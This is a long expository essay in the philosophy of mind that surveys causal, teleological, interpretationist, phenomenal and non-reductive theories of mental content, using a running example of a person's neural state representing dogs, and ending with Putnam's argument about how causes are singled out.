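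However, the theory has trouble explaining why Ada's D means *dog*. She is afraid of dogs and crosses the road when D occurs. If she wants to avoid dogs, then D represents a dog ahead, since that is when crossing satisfies the desire. But the desire's content must come from somewhere else. If learning favoured the desire because it kept her from being bitten, then perhaps she wants to avoid being bitten, and D means *animal that bites*, so Agar's problem about predators recurs.

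Alvin Plantinga and Tyler Burge have objected that selection favors useful beliefs, whether or not they are true. Most people, for example, may overrate their social standing and do better in life because of it. Papineau replies that such a belief can have two functions, just as large earlobes may help with both hearing and cooling. Believing that you are popular may keep up your courage, but if you enter a popularity contest to win a hundred dollars, you will get the money only if the belief is true. Papineau holds that only the second function, guiding action towards what the person currently wants, determines content. This reply seems fair if the theory can first explain what people want.

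### Content as what the senses respond to

Neander came to think that what a perceptual state represents depends on how the state arises instead of how the animal uses it. She started from what she called response functions, such as the pineal gland's function of secreting melatonin *in response to* dimming light. A sensory system can also have the function of producing a certain state in response to a certain cause, and on her theory the state represents that cause. She added a condition to exclude causes such as light and retinal patterns.

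A system can have a response function only for something that affected its ancestors. The rabbits' visual systems responded to a certain shape, size and way of moving, and a dog's appetite for rabbits affected those systems only through these visible features. The rabbit's state therefore represents roughly *something with a doggish look*. Fodor had used this description as an objection, but in Neander's later theory it is the only correct one, and the reason for choosing it is causal.

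On this view, a rabbit that freezes at a stuffed dog is not mistaken, but one that freezes at a bush because of brain damage is. Neander thought such contents suited the science of vision, which explains how animals register the surface features of things before their deeper properties. Her theory also avoids the problem about hawks, because the neurons never responded to the absence of hawks.

Neander's theory is limited because it allows a representation to be only about things that can cause it. As Millikan noted, tomorrow never causes anyone's thoughts about tomorrow. This doesn't refute the theory, which Neander offered only for sensory representations, but D is a concept as well as a response to what Ada sees. Ada can token D when she hears a question about Fido or notices a lead missing from its hook. The theory may therefore explain how Ada's brain represents a doggish shape without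 explaining how she thinks of dogs.

### The kimu

Paul Pietroski devised a story in 1992 to show that theories based on use assign the wrong contents. The kimu are simple, colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives one of them a brain state, B, that red things cause. Kimu with the mutation enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. Their only enemies, the snorf, hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from the snorf.

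It seems natural to say that B represents red. But kimu benefited only from being where there were no snorf, not from red things as such. On Millikan's theory, B therefore means something like *no snorf here*, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Pietroski finds this incredible. A kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one in front of it. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would hurry towards it.

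Millikan accepts the result and separates the property that causes a state from the property it represents. She asks how else a tortoise could represent something as food, since it can't see that the thing is nutritious. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing red. But wanting to see red would be reason enough, and an explanation of an animal's behaviour need not give the best possible reason for it.

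The flag is weaker evidence than it looks, because Millikan can also predict that the kimu will run towards it. The flag causes B, and B leads them to approach. She would add only that B is false on this occasion. The two sides disagree about whether the kimu have made a mistake, and observing their movements could not settle that.

Papineau has a more useful reply. The story tells us only that red things cause B and that B makes the kimu climb. If B does nothing else, it isn't so strange to read it as a sign of safety. We find *red* more natural because we imagine creatures with ordinary colour vision, who could also use B to find apples or avoid blood. But if B served all these purposes, a theory based on use could give it the content *red*, because redness might be what the successful uses had in common.

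This also suggests how D could come to mean *dog*. If Ada used D only to avoid being bitten, it might mean *animal that bites*. But she also uses it to decide what to pat, when to fetch a lead, and which animal will come when someone calls "Fido". A fox or a cat would serve some of these purposes, but only a dog would serve them all. The more uses a state has, the fewer conditions could explain its success in all of them. Undetached dog parts, however, would still fit as well as dogs do.

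### Functions acquired within a lifetime

Ada's ancestors may have needed to detect dogs, but not traffic lights. Fodor doubted that natural selection could act on single representations in a brain as adaptable as ours. If it did, we would have innate ideas of skyscrapers and film stars. So most human concepts must get their functions, if they have any, during a person's life.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske proposed that a state acquires a function when learning recruits it to control behaviour. Suppose D indicates dogs when Ada is small, but doesn't yet affect what she does. She enjoys patting dogs, while other animals run away or scratch her. In time, D comes to make her reach out *because* it indicates dogs. Dretske held that this gives D the function of indicating them. The consequences of her actions play the role that a teacher played in his earlier theory, so nobody's intentions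 are involved. He also distinguished a triggering cause, which sets off a movement on one occasion, from a structuring cause, which explains why the brain is wired to produce that movement. A dog Ada meets today triggers D, and D makes her reach out because it indicated dogs in the past.

The fox that could have come a day early is still a problem for Dretske, because he kept his strict notion of indication. A theory like Millikan's avoids this problem because it depends on what actually made Ada's behaviour succeed, and a fox that never came contributed nothing to that success. If the fox had come, it would have run away, which would have weakened the connection between D and reaching out.

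In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, Garson and Papineau (2019) describe how this kind of selection might work in the brain. A rat enters a new environment that contains edible red things and inedible blue things. One neuron responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third neuron that makes the rat eat. The rat tries both kinds of thing but gets food only from the red ones, so the connection from the "red" neuron survives and the other disappears. Garson and Papineau conclude that the surviving connection has acquired the function of causing the rat to eat, even if no rat had ever encountered such objects before.

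They support this with research on dopamine. An unexpected reward makes certain neurons in the midbrain release a burst of dopamine, and one plausible hypothesis is that this strengthens whichever connections had just helped produce the rewarded behaviour. This would explain how new functions arise, but it would not settle which theory of content to accept, since activity in the surviving connection represents *edible* on a theory based on use and *red* on Neander's.

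Justine Kingsbury argues that functions require reproduction, and neural connections don't reproduce. Without this requirement, she argues, hard rocks on a beach would have the function of being hard, because their hardness makes them last longer than soft ones. Garson and Papineau reply that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's chances of survival. Connections in the brain compete with each other, but one rock doesn't last longer because another has worn away. They also point out that selection in the brain can build on its earlier results. The first reply is stronger, since they admit that some functions, such as the camouflage of dark moths, may not need a series of improvements.

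Millikan offers another route to new functions. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching the branch it sits on, even if no chameleon has met that shade before, because natural selection favoured a mechanism for matching whatever the animal sits on. Similarly, natural selection may have given us learning mechanisms whose products have functions suited to our own surroundings. Garson and Papineau accept this for classical conditioning, in which an animal comes to associate a bell with food. But they think that learning from rewards creates functions directly, and they use addiction as an example. Drugs can release dopamine without any biological benefit, and so strengthen connections that lead a person to seek them. If the function of those connections is to make the person seek the drug, that function can't come from what natural selection designed the learning mechanism to do. The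 example works only if the connections have a function at all, which a critic could deny.

Functions acquired in this way also belong to the individual. In *Whose purposes?*, González de Prado Salas argues that evolved purposes belong to lineages rather than to individual organisms, and so can't account for intentionality. *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics* (2024) examines the related charge that teleosemantic theories use evolutionary history to explain what happens in an individual. Whether or not these objections succeed in the case of rabbits, the rat's connections were shaped by its own history.

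For more complex concepts, Garson and Papineau look to a later proposal of Millikan's. Suppose someone's brain has a mechanism that responds to both candyfloss and fibreglass insulation, and treats them as one substance. He eats some candyfloss and judges that the stuff is sweet, then tries the fibreglass and judges that it isn't. Because the judgements contradict each other, he discards or refines the mechanism. This kind of selection favours mechanisms that track a single thing. But contradiction is a relation between contents, so Millikan needs to describe the conflict in terms of how the brain's states interact, without relying on what they mean.

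Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines functions with relations between a system and its surroundings. He begins with "task functions", which are outcomes that a system produces robustly, in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. Something must also have stabilised these outcomes, such as natural selection, learning, or their contribution to the individual's survival. Shea then asks which relations between the system's inner states and the world explain how the system produces these outcomes.

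One such relation is correlation, as between the rabbit's neurons and predators. Another is structural correspondence, in which relations among inner states match relations among things outside. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, different cells fire in different places, and the connections between cells can match the distances between places. If the rat uses those connections to choose a route, the match helps to explain how it gets there. Shea's theory therefore doesn't need a clear division between producers and consumers, which is an advantage in brains where most parts affect each other. But the rabbit's neurons correlate with doggish looks as well as with predators, and both correlations help to explain why freezing works, so Shea still has to say which explanation fixes content.

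### A creature without a history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing an exact physical replica of him. Swampman would walk to Davidson's house, greet his friends and appear to discuss philosophy. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on a selected-effects theory none of his brain states has a function, and he therefore has no beliefs or desires. A fox at dusk would cause the same pattern in a swamp replica of Ada as in Ada, but only Ada would be making a mistake.

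Some defenders accept this. Neander argued that anything so intricately organised in nature is the product of selection, so we are used to inferring functions from appearances, and this habit misleads us about Swampman. Others compare the case to whales, which people classed as fish until they had a better theory.

Papineau used to give this kind of reply. As he explains in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, he changed his mind when a student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople and eat them. If they can't make plans or form relationships, they seem no better protected than cows. Papineau agreed that killing and eating them would obviously be wrong, and looked for an answer that didn't deny that they have minds.

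Papineau now argues that merely possible creatures are irrelevant. He claims only that states with a history of selection play the role of beliefs and desires in the actual world. Similarly, chemists discovered that the liquid we drink and wash in is H2O, and an imaginary world where a different liquid served those purposes would not prove them wrong. Papineau's theory would be false if there were many real Swamppeople, but there are none.

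This protects the theory from the example but creates another problem. If Swampman could have beliefs, having a belief must consist in something he shares with Davidson, and they don't share a history. Selection might then explain how creatures with beliefs came to exist without being what makes a thought be about dogs rather than foxes. Peter Schulte similarly objects that even the possibility of a Swampman with beliefs conflicts with the aim of reducing content to function. Papineau answers that every actual representing system has a history of selection, and that in practice we need that history to work out what the system's parts do. But needing history to discover what a state represents doesn't show that history determines what it represents.

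Other philosophers avoid the problem by not requiring a history. Bence Nanay, for example, holds that a trait's function is what *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner appeals to an agent's ability to detect its errors when its predictions fail and to represent the world better in future. Swampman could meet such conditions at once. These theories must explain error without relying on history, and critics doubt that Nanay's account of function can.

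Functions acquired within a lifetime only partly solve the problem. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, suggests that Swampman's thoughts might lack meaning at first but soon gain it as his brain adjusts them to his surroundings. Garson and Papineau's view seems to allow this, since they hold that selection among neural connections can create functions without evolution. On her first evening, the swamp replica of Ada would have crossed the road just as Ada did, but she could not mistake a fox for a dog until she had spent a few weeks patting dogs and frightening off foxes.

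## Views that give up restricting causes in non-mental terms

Some philosophers think that no condition stated without mental terms will single out dogs among the causes of Ada's neural pattern D. They look instead to the purposes of whoever is explaining her behaviour, to the interpretation that makes the best sense of her, or to her conscious experience. Others say that content is real but needs no such basis.

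### The theorist's purposes

Two correlations could explain why freezing protects rabbits, one with predators and one with doggish looks. Shea prefers the one with predators because it explains the rabbit's survival more directly. Doggish looks explain it only if we add that things with that look are usually predators. Frances Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, objects that directness gives us a reason to prefer one explanation but no reason to think that the neurons are about predators, since the rabbit exploits both correlations equally. (Her example is a frog catching flies, but the point carries over.) She says the trouble is that there are "too many objective correlations".

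Shea can reply that whether an explanation needs an extra premise isn't a matter of taste. That seems right once we know the rabbit's task. If the task is to escape predators, the correlation with predators explains success directly. But selection favoured a whole chain of effects, as in Neander's antelopes, including keeping still when something doggish appears. If that is the task, the correlation with doggish looks explains success directly.

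In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan accepts that theorists' interests settle which of a state's causes it represents, and concludes that content is not, strictly speaking, part of cognitive science. Egan separates the vehicle, the physical state that carries content, from the content itself. A neuroscientist's theory describes the vehicles, the mathematical function they compute, and what they normally correlate with in the animal's surroundings. That is enough to explain how the animal succeeds and why it sometimes fails. Saying that a state represents an edge or a dog adds a "gloss", an informal description that connects the theory with the ability we wanted to understand.

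A gloss has to fit what the state correlates with. Nobody could justify reading an animal's brain states as share prices unless those states followed the market. But many causes correlate with D, and theorists choose among them according to their purposes. Someone who wants to know why Ada crossed the road will say that D represents a dog, because the explanation has to connect her with what was in the road. Someone studying how her eyes cope with dim light may prefer to say that D represents a certain shape. Egan says theorists don't choose "undetached dog parts" because they write in a public language, and public languages divide the world into things like dogs.

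Egan's book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) extends this view to ordinary talk about beliefs. Her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* summarises it in three claims: there is no special relation between a mental state and what it is about, the same state could have had a different content or none, and people attribute content because doing so serves some purpose. She compares attributing a belief to measuring temperature. We use the number 20 to describe how warm a room is without supposing that the room contains a number.

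Nico Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that although we may be unable to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on our interests. Orlandi draws a comparison with a barometer, which can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge depending on the system it is part of. The comparison is awkward for a realist, though, because people decide what a barometer is for. Orlandi also raises a harder question for Egan. If the belief that it is raining isn't related to rain in any substantive way, why does attributing that belief pick out the very state that makes someone fetch an umbrella?

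Other critics doubt that the theory can avoid mentioning content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, point out that neuroscientists find vehicles by looking for activity that correlates with what they take to be its content, such as a feature of a stimulus. They then revise the vehicle and the content together, perhaps moving from a single cell to a whole population. An experimenter would not have found D without a guess about its content. This describes laboratory practice well, but it doesn't show that a finished theory must mention content. An experimenter can record that D occurs when dogs appear on a screen without claiming that D is *about* dogs. Mace and Roskies allow that a purely causal account might eventually be possible.

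There is also the question of the theorist's own thoughts. A purpose has content, so if D is about dogs only relative to somebody's purposes, then those purposes are about Ada only relative to somebody else's. Egan could say that this regress is harmless, because a causal account of each brain would be complete without any gloss. But then it isn't simply a fact about Ada that she was wrong on Saturday. She was wrong relative to one gloss and right relative to another. *Why I’m Not a Content Pragmatist* describes the view as agreeing with eliminativists, who deny that there is any such thing as content. The problem of too many causes dissolves, since no cause has to be the right one, but so does Ada's mistake as most people understand it. (Putnam thought that interests also decide which of an event's causes we call *the* cause.)

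### The interpretation that makes most sense

Interpretationists try to replace the theorist's purposes with general standards for a good interpretation. Donald Davidson held that an interpreter should take a speaker to be mostly right and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. Daniel Dennett held that a creature has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as rational. *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* (Chalmers 2021) describes a simple version of interpretationism, on which a mental symbol refers to cats if reading it that way best rationalises the actions associated with it.

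This view gives an attractive account of the fox. Suppose the animal Ada saw at dusk walks under a street lamp, and she says, "Oh, it's only a fox." Her correction makes sense only if she had thought it was a dog, since she would have had nothing to take back if D had meant *dog-or-fox*. The interpretationist doesn't need to exclude the fox from the causes of D, because they can accept that Ada made one mistake if the interpretation makes sense of everything else she does.

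However, an interpretation can make everything a speaker accepts true and still be wrong. David Lewis treated everything a speaker accepts as one large theory, and looked for the assignment of things to names and properties to predicates that comes closest to making that theory true. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, explains why this isn't enough. Putnam had shown that almost any consistent theory is true on some assignment. For example, we can let "Fido" refer to the Moon, and "dog" apply to the Moon and to every dog except Fido. "Fido is a dog" is still true, and if we adjust every other word in the same way, everything else that was true stays true.

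The same trick brings back the disjunction problem. An interpretation could apply "dog" to all dogs and to the few foxes that Ada mistakes for dogs without ever finding out, and apply "fox" to the remaining foxes. Her mistaken judgments about those few foxes would then be true, and "No fox is a dog" would stay true as well. This interpretation is therefore better than the ordinary one if fit is the only criterion.

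Lewis's solution was to require an interpretation to assign reasonably natural properties to predicates. Some ways of grouping things are more natural than others, whatever anyone thinks about them. Philosophers call natural properties reference magnets, because on this view they attract the words and thoughts that roughly fit them. The class of dogs is more natural than the class of dogs plus Ada's undiscovered foxes, so D means *dog* although the other reading fits better. Stalnaker thinks the underlying assumption is hard to deny, since it is only that natural groupings differ from artificial ones.

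Undetached dog parts seem to require a stronger assumption. They are hardly an arbitrary collection, so Lewis would have to say that dogs are more natural than their parts. In the comments on Gualtiero's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Dan Ryder defends a similar preference in teleosemantics by comparing it with physics. Protons attract electrons, and nobody thinks it is just as good to say that undetached proton parts do. He argues that anyone who rejects all such preferences must reject realism about far more than content. In the same discussion, Daniel Weiskopf calls the assumptions about properties that would solve Quine's problem "arguably non-naturalistic". But the assumption that dogs are more natural than their parts doesn't mention content, so it isn't circular in the way critics of causal theories allege.

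Lewis's version of interpretation doesn't presuppose an interpreter, whose thoughts would need content of their own. One assignment can fit Ada better than another even if nobody ever works this out, just as a key can fit a lock that nobody has tried it in. To compare the assignments, we ask how true and how reasonable her beliefs would be on each, without assuming that she already has any of those beliefs. The account risks circularity, however, if a reasonable thinker is just one whom people like us find intelligible, because it would then depend on interpreters whose thoughts already have content.

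Putnam raised a subtler version of the worry. He argued that the rule that words refer to natural properties is itself more theory, and that we could reinterpret "natural" so that the rule came out true on a bizarre assignment of referents too. Lewis answered that an interpretation has to *obey* the rule, rather than make it true, and that the thinker doesn't have to believe it. Stalnaker finds this wholly persuasive. The theorist has to state the rule in words that refer to something, but so does anyone with a theory about how language relates to the world, and the aim isn't to convince a sceptic who doubts that words refer.

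Stalnaker is less happy with what the view implies about simple thoughts. If a whole theory fixes what each of its words refers to, then someone who says that Aristotle was fond of dogs is saying that whoever fits the Aristotle role was related to whatever fits the dog role by whatever relation fits the fondness role. Even a simple statement then tacitly refers to everything else the speaker accepts. Lewis worked out the account for language, although he thought it better to begin with thought. Stalnaker also doesn't see how to restate it for thinkers whose thoughts may not have the structure of sentences.

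Chalmers thinks that work on these problems stalled in the mid-1990s because no single theory covered every kind of thought. Causal and teleological theories were promising for perception but not for concepts like democracy. Interpretationist theories handled those concepts better, but left too many assignments of content equally good. More recent theories have two tiers. In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), J. R. G. Williams adopts Neander's teleological theory for perception and adds an interpretationist theory of thought. Fixing the contents of perception leaves far fewer ways to interpret thought. For Ada, the first tier might supply the content *something with a doggish look*. The second might supply *dog*, because that best explains why she pats some things with that look and takes back what she said about others.

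This is probably the most promising way to develop interpretationism, but it moves part of the problem to the content of perception. Interpretation can settle the choice between dogs and foxes, or between dogs and doggish looks, only after something else has determined that Ada's perceptual states are about looks rather than light or retinal patterns. Williams relies on Neander for that, so any problem with how she excludes those causes is also a problem for him.

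### What it is like to think of a dog

In Adam Pautz's two-tier theory, the first tier is conscious experience. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality hold more generally that experience is the basic source of content. ("Phenomenal" refers to what it is like to be in a state.) They reject the assumption, common when causal theories were new, that we can explain what thoughts are about first and consciousness later.

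Horgan and Tienson (2002) argue for the view by imagining phenomenal duplicates, two creatures whose experience is exactly alike throughout their existence. Suppose Ada has a duplicate that is only a brain in a vat, and both seem to see a picture hanging crooked. Each experience is accurate only if a picture is there and hanging crooked. Both might then seem to check it with a spirit level, or seem to discover that it is a hologram. Horgan and Tienson conclude that the duplicates share a great deal of content, including beliefs, hopes and even scientific theories, although nearly all the brain's beliefs about its surroundings may be false.

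They then argue that experience depends only on the brain. Things outside the brain affect experience by sending signals through the senses, and the same signals would have produced the same experience whatever their source. If that is right, there is a kind of content that doesn't depend on outside causes, learning or evolution. Causal and teleological theories would then be mistaken in principle, because they make all content depend on such things.

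A causal theorist will probably resist at the first step, because granting that the vat brain's experience feels the same doesn't require granting that it is about pictures and walls. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, object that the argument needs experience and content to vary together in a certain way, which Horgan and Tienson haven't shown. Bailey and Richards are especially doubtful about thoughts that go beyond perception. *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* (2019) adds that it isn't clear which kind of content is supposed to be fixed by experience.

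For thoughts that go beyond perception, Horgan and Tienson rely on introspection. They say that thinking that rabbits have tails is plainly a different experience from thinking that collections of undetached rabbit parts have tail-subsets, so Quine's alternative is no real rival. In reply to the suggestion that the difference is only in the words that run through one's head, they say that people often have thoughts without words, as when a cook reaches for a tool in a cupboard while talking about something else. The same sounds can also be experienced differently. "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" seems like noise until one hears the third word as a verb and understands the sentence as being about dogs that other dogs follow. David Pitt argued in 2004 that we can know directly which thought we are having, and that we couldn't if we didn't experience different thoughts differently.

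The view answers the distality problem well, because experience presents redness as belonging to a pen or a chair at a distance, never as a state of one's own retina. It also seems to give a way to distinguish *dog* from *dog-or-fox*. At dusk, Ada has the experience of thinking that there is a dog ahead, which differs from the experience of wondering whether it is a dog or a fox. The fox caused her experience, but on this view that is no special reason to count it as the content.

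Even so, we still have to choose among kinds to say which animals her thought is true of. Horgan and Tienson accept that experience alone doesn't settle this. In their example, a thought about cats presupposes that certain small furry creatures belong to a natural kind, and the thinker's surroundings determine which kind that is. But the animals Ada has met belong to several natural kinds: dogs, members of the dog family and mammals, just as Prinz's founding monarch was also a butterfly and an insect. If Ada's experience specifies the right level, we need to know how. Thinking *dog* might feel different from thinking *mammal* only because the contents differ, in which case the feel would indicate the content without determining it. Fodor faced the same question about asymmetric dependence.

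Angela Mendelovici offers a more modest version. According to Chalmers's summary of her 2018 book, experience gives mental states only thin contents, and we get richer ones by spelling out what we mean in terms of the thin ones. Experience might then supply only a doggish look, and the rest of the content of Ada's thought would have to come from how she would spell it out.

Mendelovici also has an argument, first published in 2013, that would count against causal theories even if they could solve the problem of too many causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the general objections to causal theories. A state reliably misrepresents if it is wrong in the same way every time, in good conditions as well as bad. Colour may be an example. Some philosophers think that physical surfaces reflect light but have none of the colours we seem to see on them. If so, every experience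 of red is mistaken. But if the content of the experience is whatever regularly causes it in the right way, then the content is some property of the surface, and the experience is usually correct. Mendelovici objects that a theory of content shouldn't rule out such a widespread error in advance.

Artiga replied in the same year that teleosemantics allows for most cases of reliable misrepresentation. If all predators died out, for example, the rabbits' neurons would still fire at bushes and would be wrong every time. The theory can't allow for a state that has never been right, because a state's content depends on some past success. Artiga argued that excluding such cases is not a fault, and that the theory doesn't imply an objectionable view of colour.

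His reply deals with errors that began at some point, but people are supposed to have always been wrong about colour. Seeing red may have helped our ancestors find ripe fruit even if no fruit was ever red in the way it looked. A defender of teleosemantics would say that finding the fruit shows the experience was accurate. Mendelovici would say that we know from experience how the fruit looked, and that the fruit wasn't that way. So the argument is strongest for someone who already thinks experience tells us what our perceptions represent. If the argument succeeds, the right content may not be on the list of causes.

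The main problem for phenomenal intentionality is that nobody has a naturalistic account of consciousness. Causal theorists had hoped that aboutness would be easier to explain than consciousness. If aboutness depends on experience, the choice among causes no longer matters much, but explaining how a piece of tissue could be about anything is as hard as explaining how it could have experiences.

### Content without a definition

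Non-reductive realists think that content is real but doesn't have to be explained in other terms. They say psychologists and ordinary people are right to appeal to it, whether or not anyone can complete Fodor's sentence "R represents S if and only if C". Tyler Burge defends this view for perception in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He argues that the science of perception already uses states that can be accurate or inaccurate to explain how people and animals see, and that a successful science doesn't need philosophers to define its terms.

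Fodor feared that if content couldn't be naturalised it might not exist, and that practically everything he believed would then be false. Stich and Laurence (1994), in *Intentionality and Naturalism*, argue that these fears are unfounded. They survey several things that "naturalising" might mean, and claim that failure wouldn't be both likely and worrying on any of them. If it means giving a definition, failure is likely, since attempts to define ordinary words nearly always fail, as Fodor himself insisted. But nobody infers from the difficulty of defining "pig" that there are no pigs. It also doesn't follow that beliefs cause nothing or that there are no psychological laws. John Wilkes Booth's shot caused Lincoln's death even though we may be unable to define "shot" or "died", and there are laws of physics that mention force and mass even though those terms may be indefinable too.

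They also consider a demand for the essence of representation, on the model of the discovery that water is H2O. Many real things, such as chairs, seem to have no hidden essence of that sort. A non-reductive realist can still say that content depends on the physical world, in the sense that two physically identical worlds could not differ in what people think. That dependence doesn't require a formula that anyone could write down.

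Boghossian came to non-reductive realism partly by elimination. He found the proposed reductions unsuccessful, in part because ideal conditions for belief seem to depend on a thinker's other beliefs. He also argued that we can't coherently deny that there is content. Someone who says that all claims about content are false treats those claims as meaningful, since a sentence without content can't be false. Chirimuuta makes a related objection to Egan in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*. If scientists mention only causes in their explanations because they have agreed to explain things that way, then the absence of content from those explanations isn't a discovery and gives us no reason to think less of content.

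These arguments show that a causal theorist's failure wouldn't prove that thoughts are about nothing, but the failure would still matter. We can't define "pig", but we know a good deal about how pigs come to exist and why they differ from sheep. We would like to know as much about why D is about dogs, and it would be disappointing to have no explanation.

Burge says more about some of the causes. When a dog walks away from Ada, its image on her retina shrinks, but the dog doesn't look to her as if it is shrinking. Her visual system compensates for the change, and Burge thinks such abilities distinguish perceiving things in the world from merely registering stimulation. This compensation is a good reason to think that her perceptions are about the dog's size, not the image's. Burge can offer it as evidence of what they represent without claiming that it defines representation, so it doesn't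 have to hold in every case. It is less help in ruling out undetached dog parts, because they stay the same size whenever the dog does.

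## Does causation itself single out the relevant cause?

Most of the restrictions so far start with the causes of D, the neural pattern that represents dogs for Ada, and exclude some of them. Egan holds that a theorist's interests settle what a state represents, but Hilary Putnam argued in *Renewing Philosophy* (1992) that interests already settle what we call a cause. Interests are states with content, so if he was right, a causal theory presupposes content as soon as it uses the word "cause", even before it mentions normal conditions or functions.

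### The heart attack and the pressure cooker

Putnam's chapter *A Theory of Reference* contains the counterexamples to Fodor's conditionals and also an argument about a man called John. John has high blood pressure, ignores his doctor's advice about diet and exercise for years, and then has a heart attack. Someone who wonders what John could have done differently will say that his habits caused it, while someone who wonders what would have happened if he had been healthier to begin with will say that his blood pressure did. Both factors contributed, and each answer is correct in its context.

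In another example, a pressure cooker explodes because its valve is stuck. The explosion also required the rest of the vessel to have no holes through which steam could escape. Yet nobody would ordinarily call the absence of holes the cause of the explosion, or even *a* cause, although a stuck valve is itself only the absence of a hole in a particular place. We treat the intact vessel as background because we take it for granted and expect other people to do the same.

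Putnam then points out that to be interested in something, one has to be able to think about it. So if what counts as a cause depends on our interests, a theory that explains thinking in terms of causes is circular.

The premise that we pick causes out of a larger set is much older. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe 2009) quotes John Stuart Mill's view that "the real cause, is the whole of these antecedents". Mill thought we had no philosophical right to call only one of them the cause. David Lewis called this selection "invidious discrimination" and had nothing to say about how people do it. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whom Putnam cites, took the choice more seriously in *Causation in the Law* (1959), because courts have to make it. They held that people usually count a factor as a cause if it is a voluntary human act or a departure from the normal course of things. We say that a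 spark caused a house fire and treat the oxygen in the air as a mere condition. But if a factory keeps oxygen out of part of its process and a fire starts when some leaks in, we would say that the oxygen caused the fire.

Mill's claim threatens a causal theory of content only if the theory can't count every contributing cause, and Putnam argues that Fodor's theory can't. Past speakers of English contribute to every present use of the word "cat", since without them there would be no such word. If they didn't contribute, cats wouldn't cause anyone to say "cat". But if cats didn't cause anyone to say it, past speakers would still contribute to whatever use the word had. The word's link to cats therefore depends asymmetrically on its link to past speakers, whereas Fodor's theory requires the word's other causal links to depend asymmetrically on its link to cats.

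The same goes for Ada's blood supply. If it contributed nothing to D, dogs couldn't cause D, but if dogs couldn't cause D, any other cause of D would still depend on the blood supply. So if we count every contributing cause, Fodor's test picks out the blood supply rather than the dogs. Fodor knew how much depended on the notion of a cause. Putnam reports that Fodor wrote that he had "wasted a lot of time that I could have put in sailing" if "the cause" was a semantic notion.

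### Doing without "the cause"

Putnam didn't think interests make causal claims arbitrary. In *Materialism and Relativism*, the next chapter of his book, he complains that Noam Chomsky had read him as saying they do. He answers that we can't choose our interests at will, and that some are more reasonable than others. If a Marxist says capitalism caused John's heart attack, we can ask for an argument. Putnam adds that the two explanations of the heart attack don't conflict, because we can restate each as a claim about what would have prevented it. John would have escaped it if he had followed his doctor's advice, even with his high blood pressure, or if his blood pressure had been normal, even with his bad habits.

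A causal theorist can accept these restatements without appealing to anyone's interests, because both conditionals are true no matter who is asking. A speaker's interests explain why the speaker mentions one of them, but don't seem to make it true.

Putnam would also deny that the conditionals are independent of our interests. Suppose he forgets to turn on the gas stove, and his wife says that there would be hot water for coffee if he had turned it on. She is right, even though there are freakish but physically possible situations in which the stove is lit and the water stays cold. We ignore those situations as irrelevant, and Putnam holds that this judgment is normative. He doesn't think we can justify ignoring them just by calling them improbable, because every situation is improbable in some respect.

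That last reply is weak. The exact arrangement of molecules in a kitchen is improbable on any morning, but the conditional depends on how probable hot water is, given a lit stove and an ordinary supply of gas. That probability doesn't depend on anyone's interests, though interests might still affect which circumstances we hold fixed, such as the supply of gas.

Several theories of content don't need the everyday notion of a cause. Dretske defines information by laws and probabilities, and Usher compares probabilities. Rupert counts causes, but he can count all the contributing ones, because his success rates exclude Ada's blood supply just as they exclude her heart. Putnam himself remarks that fundamental physics usually ignores the distinction between contributing causes and "the cause". These theories may fail for other reasons, but mentioning causes doesn't make them depend on anyone's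 interests.

*On Determining Reference* (Devitt 1997) makes a more general reply. A causal theorist can agree that people, not the world, single out one factor as the cause. She needs only some natural difference between the causal relation that "cat" has to cats and the one it has to dogs. Devitt finds this assumption plausible but admits he has nothing interesting to say in support of it. He argues instead that rejecting it would have unwelcome consequences. Psychology, economics and history also explain things causally, so if ordinary causation has no place in a physicalist's world, neither do the things these subjects study. Many people would then rather give up such a strict physicalism.

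The comparison with economics helps less than it seems to. An economist can use a notion of cause that depends on interests without arguing in a circle, because economics doesn't try to explain how anyone can have interests. A causal theory of content does try to explain this, so its defender needs the natural difference that Devitt assumes and has to say what it is.

### Some objective ways to rank causes

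The philosopher H. H. Price looked for a difference of this kind in *Perception* (1932). He rejected the theory that we perceive whatever causes our sensory experience, but he considered how its defenders might exclude unwanted causes. Light, the eyes and the brain help to cause all our visual experiences, and he called them standing conditions. A differential condition explains why someone has one visual experience rather than another. If Ada looks from a dog to a tree, her brain keeps working and the daylight stays much the same, but her experience changes because a different object is in front of her.

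Price's distinction doesn't mention interests, and it would let Fodor ignore Ada's blood supply. However, the pattern on her retina also changes when she looks from the dog to the tree, so it is a differential condition too. And the light is a standing condition only if we compare experiences in the same light. Paul Grice raised this sort of problem in 1961 with the example of a torch. If Ada walks home by the light of a torch that keeps changing colour, the torch affects what each of her experiences is like, but she sees the path, not the torch.

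Stephen Yablo's notion of proportionality (*Mental Causation*, 1992) concerns how much detail a cause should include. He imagined a pigeon that has been trained to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle didn't have to be scarlet, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one, but being coloured wouldn't have been enough, because the pigeon wouldn't have pecked at a blue one. A cause is proportional to its effect if it is both required and enough, and here that cause is the triangle's being red.

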